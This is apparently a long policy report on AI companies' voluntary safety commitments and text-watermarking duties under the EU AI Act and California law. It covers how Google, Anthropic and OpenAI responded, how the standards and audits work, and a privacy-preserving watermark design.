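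The reviewers applied no fixed weights, so one might give the most weight to whether a company reports accidents, and another to whether it publishes its chatbot's standing instructions. An overall grade also hides large differences between categories. Anthropic's C+ was the highest, but it combined a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for preparations against risks to humanity's survival.

For information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B−, Meta got a D+, and the other five companies got a D or D−. These grades support the broad conclusion that three companies tell the public much more than the rest. They don't show that those three release their safety tools, because none of the ten indicators in this area measures whether outsiders can use a company's detector or rerun its tests. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another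 for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could disagree with that call and still be fully open. Watermarks count in a separate area, where Google DeepMind earned praise for "strong watermark protection".

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims or easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Small changes in a grade therefore mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C in half a year, but the panel also gained a member in that time.

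The index's finding about weakened promises is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new wording of a published policy. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models come close to dangerous limits. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Reviewers judged that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the index doesn't measure that effect.

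### Promises that depend on competitors

In early 2026, Anthropic revised its policy to narrow the conditions under which it would hold back a model that could cause a catastrophe. The company would delay releasing such a model as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

In the imaginary case of Alder and Birch, Alder is eight months ahead and considers a lead of more than six months significant. It finds a danger in its new model that will take five months to fix. Birch keeps working during the delay, so after two months Alder's lead is down to six months and the clause no longer requires it to wait. If the companies had been level from the start, neither would have had to delay, and both could have released every dangerous model on schedule without breaking the promise.

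OpenAI's Charter also had a clause about competitors, under which OpenAI was supposed to stop racing if a careful rival got ahead. Under Anthropic's clause, by contrast, Anthropic no longer has to wait once a rival catches up.

There are good reasons for a clause like Anthropic's. If Birch will release an equally dangerous model next month, Alder's restraint protects the public for only a month, and Alder loses customers and the money that pays for its safety research. Admitting this beforehand is better than promising an unconditional pause and abandoning it under pressure. Axios describes a similar case from the same period, in which Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

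On a sceptical reading, a promise like this binds nobody. It can apply to only one company at a time, the one well ahead of all the others, and that company decides for itself whether its lead is still significant. Holding out also may not hurt a company competitively, and customers sometimes reward it. Axios notes that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after Anthropic's refusal.

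The honest reading is convincing for a danger that a single careless company could cause, but much weaker for a watermark. If students use one chatbot for 60% of their AI-written essays, its maker could make up to 60% of those essays checkable by acting alone. Some students would switch to a competitor without a watermark, but teachers would still benefit.

A promise that depends on competitors can still be useful if it specifies what they must do. OpenAI could have announced that it would mark all ChatGPT text from 1 March if Google and Anthropic signed the same promise by 1 February. Everyone would then have known what would trigger the duty and when. The recent calls for a joint pause in AI development are much less clear. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive would support one. But these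 proposals require many companies in several countries to stop together, and they don't define what would start or end the pause, or who would decide.

Looser pledges may also give companies less reason to use safety tools. Anthropic uses weapons classifiers to help meet its own policy's conditions for release, which is probably the best example of a voluntary promise changing what a company uses. If a company can release its model without meeting such conditions once a competitor has caught up, the classifiers are worth less to it.

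### Promises as groundwork for law

The White House called the 2023 commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues. A promise that companies only partly keep can still be useful preparation for regulation, because it gets engineers to build the tool and helps lawmakers see which wording is too vague to enforce.

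There is some evidence of this kind of learning. Wang and colleagues point out that a later set of White House commitments, on sexual images made or shared without consent, gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their products. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller safety policies as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Some of its indicators also match provisions in the EU's Code of Practice and in state laws from California, New York and Illinois. The overlap suggests that lawmakers had earlier work to draw on, though it doesn't prove that the promises led to the laws.

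Max Tegmark, who founded the institute, told Axios that the companies had spent years stalling meaningful regulation, and that the race between them might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law. OpenAI's letter supporting California's AB 3211 is a partial exception, though it was mainly about images.

Gaps in voluntary promises can also carry over into law. The 2023 White House commitments covered audio and visual content, and California's marking law, enacted the next year, covered the same kinds of content and exempted text. Lawmakers may have had their own reasons for the exemption, but companies had little reason to resist a law on marking pictures when they had already agreed to do so, and they had made no such commitment for text.

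The newest promise addresses a weakness of earlier ones by calling for outside checks. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions open. The accord is voluntary, however, and "morally binding" doesn't specify what happens to a company that fails its audit. Passing an audit of its controls also wouldn't require a company to give teachers access to its watermark detector.

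## What happened when the EU made marking compulsory?

Companies kept their promise to mark pictures more fully than their other White House commitments, but that record covered only a few large firms. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators before any European duty applied. It found adequate machine-readable marks in 19 of them (38%). Only four (8%) had an adequate way of visibly labelling deepfakes.

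Companies that sell image generators often want customers to be able to make pictures that show no sign of AI. An estate agent who adds furniture to photos of an empty flat might well pay for that. But companies also have selfish reasons to mark pictures. Models can get worse when they train on other models' output, so a developer that collects training data from the web would like to recognise AI pictures and leave them out. Marks are also useful to a social network that may be liable for harmful content. These reasons apply mainly to large companies, which may help explain why the wider market did worse than the White House signatories.

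### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A provider is a company that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name. The duty also applies to companies based outside the EU that offer their systems there, and to free, open-source systems.

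The duty applies to systems, such as an app or a website, not to the models inside them. OpenAI therefore has to mark what ChatGPT writes. If a Dutch travel agency builds a chatbot on one of OpenAI's models and offers it under its own name, the agency has its own duty to mark the chatbot's output. It would normally need OpenAI's help, because the watermark is added while the model is generating the text. Meta's *Post-hoc LLM watermarking toolkit* instead uses a second model to rewrite the finished text with a watermark. This would be awkward for a chatbot, because the rewriting takes extra computing and could change a price or a date.

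Marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Interoperable means different companies' marks and detectors work together. Providers may take account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that no existing technique meets all four requirements.

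This wording weakens OpenAI's old defence that its watermark was too easy to remove. Under Article 50, a company generally still has to mark its text even if the best watermark it has is easy to remove. It would also struggle to call text watermarking infeasible, because Google had already published a method and deployed it in a widely used product. But because the standard is the *generally acknowledged* state of the art, if a company invents a much better watermark and keeps it secret, regulators have no reason to expect anyone, including that company, to use it.

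The law exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. It also exempts some legally authorised uses in criminal investigations. Stan (2026) objected in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark could flag text the model had only proofread. Anthropic warns that proofread text can carry a mark, but a 600-word letter in which Claude corrected ten words would probably contain too little of the watermark to detect. The objection is stronger when someone asks for proofreading and Claude rewrites half the sentences.

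Organisations that use AI systems have a separate duty to add visible labels. They must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission explains that they don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. So a newspaper doesn't have to tell its readers that ChatGPT wrote an article if an editor checked it. The AI provider must still put a hidden mark in the text.

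A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Nobody has to mark old content. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. That deadline is so recent that regulators have had little time to enforce the rule against older products.

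### A detector for specialists

Article 50 requires output to be detectable but doesn't specify who must be able to detect it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives the details. Independent experts wrote it in two working groups, chaired by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can rely on its measures to show that they comply with the law. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and authorities in different countries will assess them individually. This gives companies that sell across the EU a considerable incentive to sign.

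Providers that sign agree to use two kinds of mark, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They also agree not to strip existing metadata when their systems transform a file, and to forbid users from deliberately removing it. They can choose whether to keep a log or a database of fingerprints for looking up their past output.

The Code also asks providers to let the public check content free of charge. They can do this by publishing a standard that others can build on, releasing software or running an online service. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that an earlier draft called for a free detector for "users and other interested parties". That detector sounds like the web page Aaronson wanted for ChatGPT.

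The final Code makes an exception for ordinary text. According to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, signatories restrict less reliable detection methods, such as finding a watermark in free-form text, to specialists. A company can therefore mark every essay its chatbot writes, refuse to let most teachers check for the mark, and still follow the Code.

False accusations and cheats who use a detector to test their edits are good reasons for caution, but the exception is broad. A public detector that accepted only long documents and gave an answer only when the evidence was overwhelming would do much less harm than one that judged a single paragraph. It would miss a lot of edited text, but when it missed a cheat, the teacher would be no worse off than without a detector.

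It isn't clear whether AI companies asked for the exception. AI providers took part in the drafting alongside academics, civil society groups and developers of detection tools. OpenAI said in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (11 June 2026) that it had contributed along with hundreds of others, and that the Code should stay flexible enough to reflect the limits of current techniques. A company could sincerely want flexibility because text detection is unreliable, and also be glad that it didn't have to expose its customers.

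The Code also deals with a problem that arises once several companies mark their content. Anyone who finds a suspicious text has to try every company's detector in turn. If a teacher could run an honest essay through five detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1% and with independent errors, the chance that at least one would flag it is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

For 10,000 honest essays, that means about 490 false alarms instead of 100. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt either a shared standard that sends each query to the right detector or a public signpost in the content that identifies which detector to use. A signpost is easy to attach to an image file but harder to include in copied text, because it has to be in the words themselves.

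### How Google, Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Google had the least to do, because it had already built its watermark into the Gemini app and website, as The Decoder reported. But United Nations University notes that Google has to mark more kinds of content than Anthropic, because Gemini produces text, images, audio and video, while Claude doesn't generate audio or video natively.

Anthropic signed the Code in July and applied the duty to every Claude model launched on or after 2 August. The American law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that Anthropic disclosed the change in a help-page update rather than a product announcement, and took this as a sign that the watermark was "compliance, not a new feature". Users can't turn the watermark off, and it also applies when they use supported models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

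Anthropic then extended the watermark to older models. By November its list covered 18 models, 14 of which fully supported text watermarks and content credentials. The other four (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) had partial support. Developers could also lose the watermark by accident, because text from Sonnet 4.6 may not carry it reliably if they change the temperature, a setting that controls how readily the model picks less likely words.

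OpenAI moved more slowly. On 31 July, two days before the duty began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) said the company was still working to extend its marks to text "as standards and tooling continue to mature". OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October. ChatGPT had been on the market for years, so OpenAI could argue that it had until 2 December to comply. It is less clear whether a new model inside an old product gets the same extra time, and Anthropic didn't rely on getting it.

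| Product | Method | Where | Default | Can the user opt out? | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini app and website | SynthID-Text | Not limited to the EU | On | No option announced | Approved applicants |
| Anthropic's Claude | A version of SynthID-Text | Worldwide | On for supported models | No | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex | textGrain | EU | On for eligible text | No option announced | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
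| OpenAI's models, through its API | textGrain | Worldwide | Off | The customer has to opt in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

The watermark's scope in the ChatGPT row is uncertain. OpenAI said the watermark would reach eligible users on every plan, but Rijo noted that it didn't publish what makes text eligible or which models its API option covers. Abu-Fadel (2026) added in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that OpenAI hadn't said whether the watermark would ever become the default worldwide.

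Leaving the API watermark off by default fits the law's distinction between systems and models. OpenAI told customers they could decide how watermarking suited their own transparency obligations. A business that builds a chatbot for Americans may have no such obligation. The Dutch travel agency does, and it can now switch the watermark on, but a careless agency may never do so. Anthropic's approach doesn't depend on the customer remembering to switch the watermark on, though Anthropic also tells developers to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of their products.

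Limiting ChatGPT's watermark to the EU means that European readers can still receive unmarked ChatGPT text. For example, a consultant in Chicago might have ChatGPT write a report and email it to a client in Paris. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the Act covers companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it. A regulator might decide that OpenAI should mark such a report, or that the company can't reasonably know where an email will end up. OpenAI could avoid the problem by watermarking ChatGPT's text everywhere.

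The detectors differ less than the marks. A university could apply for access to Anthropic's detector, but a student's parent couldn't. OpenAI decides who gets access case by case, and Abu-Fadel thought a newsroom might qualify. In November, TIMEWELL found that Claude's text detector was still in private preview, three months after Anthropic promised one "soon". Anthropic says it plans to expand access over time.

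Both companies do offer free public checkers for files. Anthropic's reads Claude's content credentials, and OpenAI's checks images and audio. A signature in a file is either valid or it isn't, so a checker can give a much firmer answer than a text detector, which only estimates a probability. That is a reasonable technical basis for treating files and text differently. But a company worried about losing customers would make the same distinction, because a student has more to fear from a text detector than a designer usually has from an image checker.

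### Do the other signatories mark text?

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission. Only 103 of the 266 had signed the section for providers, while 219 had signed the section on visible labels, including 56 that signed both. The provider section is also open to companies that sell detection tools, and its signatories include Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, neither of which is a major source of AI text.

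They also include Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, all of which work with language models. All five committed to marking when they signed, but it is much less clear how far each has got with text. Meta's published measures, as InfoQ described them, are for images and other media. Its research toolkit for watermarking text shows that it has the expertise, but not that its own chatbot's text is watermarked. Mistral published a paper on its new text watermark on 2 December, the day the transition period ended, though the date may be a coincidence and the paper doesn't prove that Mistral's products use the method.

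xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek and Midjourney weren't on the Commission's November list. They still have to obey Article 50 for any generative system they offer in the EU, so their absence doesn't show that they break the law. It does mean they can't use the Code to show that they comply.

An outsider can check compliance for images fairly easily. Rijsbosch and colleagues published the software they used to look for marks, so anyone could repeat their test and see whether the 38% has risen. With text, a researcher could collect 1,000 answers from a company's chatbot, but would have to ask that company whether the answers were marked. Regulators should therefore insist on access to the detectors and their error rates, even if the public doesn't get it.

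### How Claude's users reacted

Claude's watermark drew an angry response, while Google's had not. TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* included a prediction that Claude was "about to start hemorrhaging customers". By 17 August the dispute had reached the Japanese press, where クラウド Watch's *見えない透かし、消せない疑問 Claudeの透明性対応が波紋* (2026) described an eruption of protest as a consequence of complying with regulation.

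Much of this anger came before most users could have received any marked text. On 14 August Anthropic was still writing that "future Claude models" would carry the watermark, so people were reacting to the idea of it and to some false claims. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts rejected the claim that watermarks make AI writing worse. Other objections were better founded. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) highlighted Anthropic's own warning that text a person wrote could carry a mark after Claude formatted or translated it.

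Some people looked for a way to remove the mark. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, discussed a tool whose developer, Guillaume Meyer, says it can strip Claude's watermark. A program that only deleted hidden characters wouldn't work, because Claude's watermark doesn't use any. One that had another model rewrite every sentence probably would, but the user would then be handing in the other model's prose, perhaps with that model's watermark. Ordinary users can't tell whether Meyer's tool works, because they don't have access to Anthropic's detector. This is an advantage of restricting the detector, since a cheat who relies on the tool takes a risk.

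Monash Lens reported that many users cancelled their Anthropic subscriptions, but neither Anthropic nor anyone else appears to have published a number. Many cancellations could still be a small share of a company that size's customers. Suppose a service has a million subscribers and 5% of them cancel in a normal month. If 6% cancel in the month of the announcement, the extra 10,000 people could fill social media with complaints, but they are only 1% of subscribers. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare cancellations with the number it would otherwise have expected, and check how many of those people later came back.

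Such a figure would be useful because the situation closely resembled the one in OpenAI's 2023 survey, in which almost three in ten ChatGPT users expected to use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. For about seven weeks in 2026, Anthropic had announced a watermark for Claude while ChatGPT had none. That difference has continued outside the EU.

The comparison wouldn't be exact. In August many people expected ChatGPT to follow soon, which gave them less reason to switch. Few outsiders could use Claude's detector, so users were unlikely to be exposed. ChatGPT's users might also care more or less than Claude's. A small loss at Anthropic would suggest that OpenAI could have marked its text with a restricted detector without much harming its business. It would be weak evidence of what would have happened if every teacher had been able to check.

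Businesses may respond more slowly than individuals. Gartner analysts quoted in Information Age expected the new rules to make it harder for people to "pass off AI-generated content as their own". Employers may prefer a marked chatbot for that reason, even as some of their staff look for an unmarked one. Cancellations by individual subscribers are the most visible reaction, but they could therefore be a misleading measure of the total effect on revenue.

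### How much of the marking did the law cause?

The law almost certainly caused Anthropic and OpenAI to mark text when they did. Both companies gave it as their reason, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits as well with the date and, in OpenAI's case, with where it marked text.

The law also affected people outside the EU, since a Claude user in Brazil now gets watermarked text too. That may not last if Anthropic finds a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

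Google was already marking Gemini's text in 2024, so the threat of a fine can't have been its immediate reason. But the EU adopted the Act that year, and a company that expects a rule in two years may want to solve the engineering problems early.

OpenAI's decision to stop at the EU's border makes financial sense. If a company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and marking drove away 15% of its business wherever it was used, marking only in the EU would cost 3% of worldwide revenue, the same as the maximum fine. Marking everywhere would cost 15%. If marking drove away only 3% of business, the costs would be 0.6% and 3%. In either case the law gives the company a strong reason to mark text in the EU, especially as refusing could bring further fines and bad publicity, but no financial reason to mark it anywhere else.

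But a cautious company with no fear of losing customers could have limited the launch to the same places. Companies often release new products in only part of the world at first, and the watermark OpenAI launched was not the one it had withheld. The new watermark, textGrain, keeps more variety in the model's answers, so the company can point to a technical improvement between 2023 and 2026. This doesn't explain why the older version was never good enough for even a small trial, but it makes the technical explanation more credible than if OpenAI had switched on the old tool.

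OpenAI had to comply whatever its motive, so its compliance doesn't show why it waited. What it does outside the EU after a year of experience will be better evidence. If the watermark works well in the EU and few customers leave, but OpenAI still doesn't extend it, its stated wish to learn from one region first will no longer be a convincing reason for limiting it to the EU.

### California's free detector

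California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect on the same day as Article 50. The two laws are similar for pictures, but California's covers only images, video and audio. CREATe called it "very similar" to Article 50 and suggested that Claude's text watermark might help Anthropic comply with it too, although the California law doesn't cover text.

For the content it does cover, California is stricter about detection. A company whose generative AI system has more than a million monthly users must offer a free public tool that checks whether the system made or altered a file. People must be able to upload the file or link to it. The company can place reasonable limits on access for security, but it can't restrict the tool to approved researchers. The tool must show what it finds about the file's origin without revealing personal information about the user.

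The company must also put a hidden disclosure in the files its system makes and let users add a visible one. If it licenses the system to another business, the contract must require that business to keep the system able to add these disclosures. If the company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This deals with the problem of the careless travel agency more directly than leaving each customer to work out its own duties, though again only for pictures and sound.

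California's penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so one violation that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. The EU's maximum fines are far higher, but a regulator decides how much of the maximum to impose. California's smaller penalty may still be enough to make companies comply, because a public image checker is cheap to run and unlikely to drive many customers away.

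The effect of SB 942 is hard to determine because OpenAI opened its public image checker in May 2026, less than three months before both laws took effect, and either could have influenced the timing. A clearer test would be whether smaller image generators with more than a million users, which had less reputation to protect, opened public checkers in August.

Neither law gives a teacher in Los Angeles a reliable way to tell whether AI wrote a student's essay. An essay written with ChatGPT probably has no watermark, because the student isn't in Europe. An essay written with Claude probably has one, but the teacher can't check for it unless Anthropic approves her school. She can check for free whether one of OpenAI's models made the picture on the cover.

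## What else could make release worth a company's while?

Teachers may still lack a detector even if the law requires AI output to be marked. Neither Article 50 nor California's AI Transparency Act covers misuse classifiers or evaluation methods. Other measures could reduce what a company loses by releasing a safety tool, or increase what it risks by withholding one.

### Shared standards

A shared standard saves each company the work of inventing a format and persuading everyone else to read it. It can also make companies less afraid to go first, if competitors adopt the same marks.

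Content credentials are the most developed example. When an image generator makes a picture, it writes a short statement of where the picture came from, calculates a fingerprint of the file and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if someone has altered the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches. Unlike checking a text watermark, this requires no secret, so nobody has to ask the company for access.

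Adoption is "opt-in" (C2PA, 2025), and C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that nothing in the standard stops someone from removing the credentials completely. Susser and colleagues point out that a missing credential would be suspicious only if nearly all other content, including ordinary photographs, had one. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) concludes that the specifications fall short of their own security goals.

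Credentials also do little good unless websites keep and show them. The Washington Post tested this by uploading an AI-made video to eight large social platforms. According to the AI Incident Database, all eight stripped the credentials, and only YouTube added a warning, which it put in the video's description. YouTube says it shows this information in the expanded description, which a viewer has to open. Il Sole 24 Ore explained that platforms commonly delete or corrupt such data when they process an upload.

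Platforms' labelling of AI-generated posts improved unevenly between October 2025 and March 2026. In October, Indicator found labels on only 169 of 516 posts, and the best platform, Pinterest, labelled 55%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March audit in which a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105.

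Some of the failures came from mismatched formats. Meta AI marked its images with a metadata field that IPTC designed, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Instagram recognised some of Meta's images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta was on C2PA's steering committee at the time. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined the committee too, but Meta's record suggests that membership doesn't guarantee much to users.

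Other failures were deliberate. Andy Parsons, an Adobe executive who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally. Labels can annoy the people whose posts attract viewers. Susser and colleagues recall that Meta changed its labels after users complained that the labels made real photographs retouched with AI seem machine-made. When YouTube began labelling AI videos automatically in 2026, it promised not to recommend them less or cut off their income (The Next Web, *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*). A university could similarly reduce the fear of text detectors by promising not to punish anyone on a detector's result alone.

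C2PA's main weakness is therefore that it lowers the AI company's costs without giving the platform a reason to display the result. It also hasn't produced one place where people can check for every company's marks. OpenAI's checker recognises only OpenAI's content, and Anthropic has a separate page, *Check if content is made with Claude*, for Claude's. In August 2026 Indicator reported finding detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooling all but one of the detectors.

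### Why text watermarks have no common test

Companies might compete to offer the most reliable text watermark if buyers and regulators could compare the watermarks. They can't at present, because companies such as OpenAI and Mistral choose the texts and error rates for their own tests. Nemecek and colleagues found that academic benchmarks also differ in passage length, attack methods and false positive rate, so a watermark could pass one benchmark and fail another.

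Laws often leave specific limits for another body to set. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek et al.) notes that the US Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollution limits. Nobody has yet set equivalent requirements for watermarks. Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't define "robust", and California's law requires marks to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as is technically feasible. The EU's Code of Practice lets companies use their own tests until common ones exist. The European Commission can impose common rules if it finds the Code inadequate, but it hasn't used that power to produce a test specific enough to run.

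The same paper reports a small trial that illustrates the difficulty. The researchers marked five texts, five sound clips, five images and five videos, then altered each in two ways. Detectors still recognised 19 of the 20 altered images and videos, but only 1 of the 20 altered texts and sound clips. Five samples of each kind are far too few to rank products. The changes to the texts were also drastic, since GPT-4o paraphrased or summarised each one, and Anthropic concedes that a full rewrite removes its mark. A standard would have to settle whether a "robust" watermark should survive such changes.

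Nemecek and colleagues propose a scorecard that would give a detector the top score if it caught at least 95% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate and at least 90% at a 0.1% rate. By OpenAI's figures, textGrain roughly meets the first target on 400-token psychology passages but misses it on 200-token ones. The standard would therefore also have to specify the length and kind of text, because otherwise companies would test on long essays and leave out code.

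### Independent audits

Outside testing could reduce customers' suspicion. Claude's users could not test Anthropic's assurances themselves, and Nemecek and colleagues argue that people in that position will assume the worst. Companies would also gain less from announcing a weak watermark if it were audited, because its score would be public.

The proposal in Nemecek and colleagues' paper on standards has three layers, which would work roughly like this:

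1. A company submits its watermark to a shared testing library. The library paraphrases, translates and otherwise edits marked text, measures how much the detector still finds, and enters the results in a public register.
2. An accredited laboratory repeats the tests on the company's premises. It sees the detector's answers but not the secret key, and it gets a limited number of queries so that nobody can use the audit to learn how to evade detection.
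3. Regulators act on the results. They can fine a company, list it publicly as failing, or keep its product out of sensitive uses such as elections and education.

The United States already has a system like this for encryption products. Private laboratories test the products, the standards agency NIST certifies the results, and government purchasing rules require that certification. The system works even though NIST has no power to regulate companies, so similar purchasing rules could work for watermarks.

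A company might submit a strong watermark for testing and run a weaker one. Publishing a hash of its settings, a short code that changes if the settings do, would make this harder, because an auditor could later confirm that the settings on file were the ones the laboratory had tested. The hash wouldn't prove which settings were running on the servers, so auditors would also need to test text from the live service. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the standard laboratory test for years, and the deception came out only when outsiders measured emissions on the road.

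Nemecek and colleagues have also set out what they want from companies and regulators after the dispute over Claude:

| Request | What outsiders could find out | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the same prompts with and without the watermark, and a detector that gives a score | Whether quality suffers, and how much editing hides the mark | The company |
| The settings in use | Whether the company switches the watermark off for predictable text such as code | The company |
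| An accredited audit of keys and error rates | Whether separate keys could identify customers | An auditor, if the company allows access |
| One agreed test procedure | How products compare | Regulators or a standards body |
| A common way to query every detector | Whether any participating company's model wrote a text | The companies together |

A company could meet the first two requests almost immediately. It can produce the paired answers by changing one setting, and its detector already calculates a score before reducing it to a verdict. Disclosing the settings wouldn't reveal the key. Companies have less excuse for withholding this evidence than for restricting the detector itself.

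The later requests are harder to meet because no body yet exists to accredit the auditors. Under the three-layer plan, every developer would submit to the shared tests, but whoever brings a system into a sensitive setting would pay for the full audit. This leaves an odd gap, because a school that bought a chatbot would need an audit, but a student who used a personal ChatGPT account for homework would not trigger one.

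Strict penalties could also backfire. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level makes companies invest more, but a high one cuts their profits, which may slow adoption or push the AI provider out of the market. A company can also pass an audit without releasing anything. An audit in 2023 might have shown how well OpenAI's watermark worked, making the technical excuse easier to judge. But OpenAI could still have left the watermark switched off.

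### A watermark that can't accuse anyone

A company could remove most of its customers' fear of exposure by deliberately building a weaker watermark, one that shows how much AI text is in a large collection but almost nothing about any single text.

Susser and colleagues compare using a watermark to measure the overall amount of AI-written text to testing a town's wastewater for a disease instead of testing each resident. Their example is the main preprint site for computer science, which stopped accepting survey and position papers after receiving large numbers of AI-written ones. The site relied on its moderators' impressions. With a watermark, it could have measured how many submissions were AI-written without accusing any particular author.

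Han and Hashimoto (2026) published a design for such a watermark in November, in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*. It borrows from randomised response, a method that survey researchers have used since the 1960s for embarrassing questions. In one version, a researcher asks people whether they use illegal drugs and has each person secretly toss a coin. Those who get heads say "yes" regardless, and the rest answer honestly. A "yes" then doesn't prove that the person uses drugs. But if 60% of the group say "yes", about 20% use drugs, because about 50 of those 60 percentage points came from people who got heads and the other 10 from the half of drug users who got tails.

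The watermark gives each possible reply a colour, green or red, with the help of a secret key. Half of all texts come out green by chance. When the model writes a green reply, the user receives it. When the reply is red, the software keeps it with probability

*e*^(−*ε*)

and otherwise throws it away and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The number *ε* sets the balance between privacy and accuracy. With *ε* = 1, the software keeps about 37% of red replies, and the share of marked replies that are green rises to

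*e* / (*e* + 1) ≈ 73%

Suppose one essay in ten came from the marked chatbot. If a teacher finds that an essay is green, the chance that the chatbot wrote it rises from 10% to only about 14%. A flag from the ordinary detector in the earlier table of essays would raise it to about 90%.

A university can still learn something from a large pile of essays. It subtracts the 50% that would be green anyway and divides by the extra greenness of marked text:

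share of marked texts = (share that are green − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50)

If 1,139 of 2,000 essays are green, about 30% of them came from the chatbot.

Han and Hashimoto tested the method on small open models. With 2,000 web-style texts and *ε* = 1, the estimates were nearly right on average, and nine in ten fell within roughly 7 percentage points of the centre. They then tested it on 100 essays answering the same question, which is closer to a single class. The typical error was about 11 points, even with the weaker privacy of *ε* = 2. A lecturer could tell a class where hardly anyone used the chatbot from one where half did, but not a class where 20% used it from one where 30% did. The method did worse on computer code, because a model has fewer ways to write a correct program.

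The design has practical problems too. At *ε* = 1 the software writes about one and a half replies for each one it delivers, which would waste a lot of computation on long answers. In the experiments, though, the colour depended only on the first 50 or 100 tokens, so a company could reject a reply early and waste much less. Small edits are a bigger problem, because changing one word in the coloured passage gives the text a new colour at random. If users edited 40% of the marked essays this way, a true share of 30% would look like 18%. Honest users often make such changes, for instance by copying only part of an answer.

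The privacy guarantee also doesn't cover someone who uses the chatbot repeatedly. About 50 of every 100 posts a person wrote without AI would be green, give or take 5, compared with about 73 if all 100 came from the chatbot, and anyone with the key could tell the difference. A company that adopted this watermark would have to warn its heaviest users or find a way to limit what the key-holder can collect.

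Still, this approach directly addresses the fears users reported in OpenAI's 2023 survey. It wouldn't help a teacher trying to check a single essay, though. Susser and colleagues also warn that a watermark that costs so little could let lawmakers appear to act while putting off harder decisions about AI content.

### Duties to publish

A disclosure law removes the disadvantage of being the only company to publish a bad result. Three sets of rules now apply, or soon will, to the developers of the most capable models:

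| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What companies must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with effect from January 2027 | Similar information, and serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | The underlying duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained power to fine in August 2026 | Detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, and public summaries where the risks call for them |

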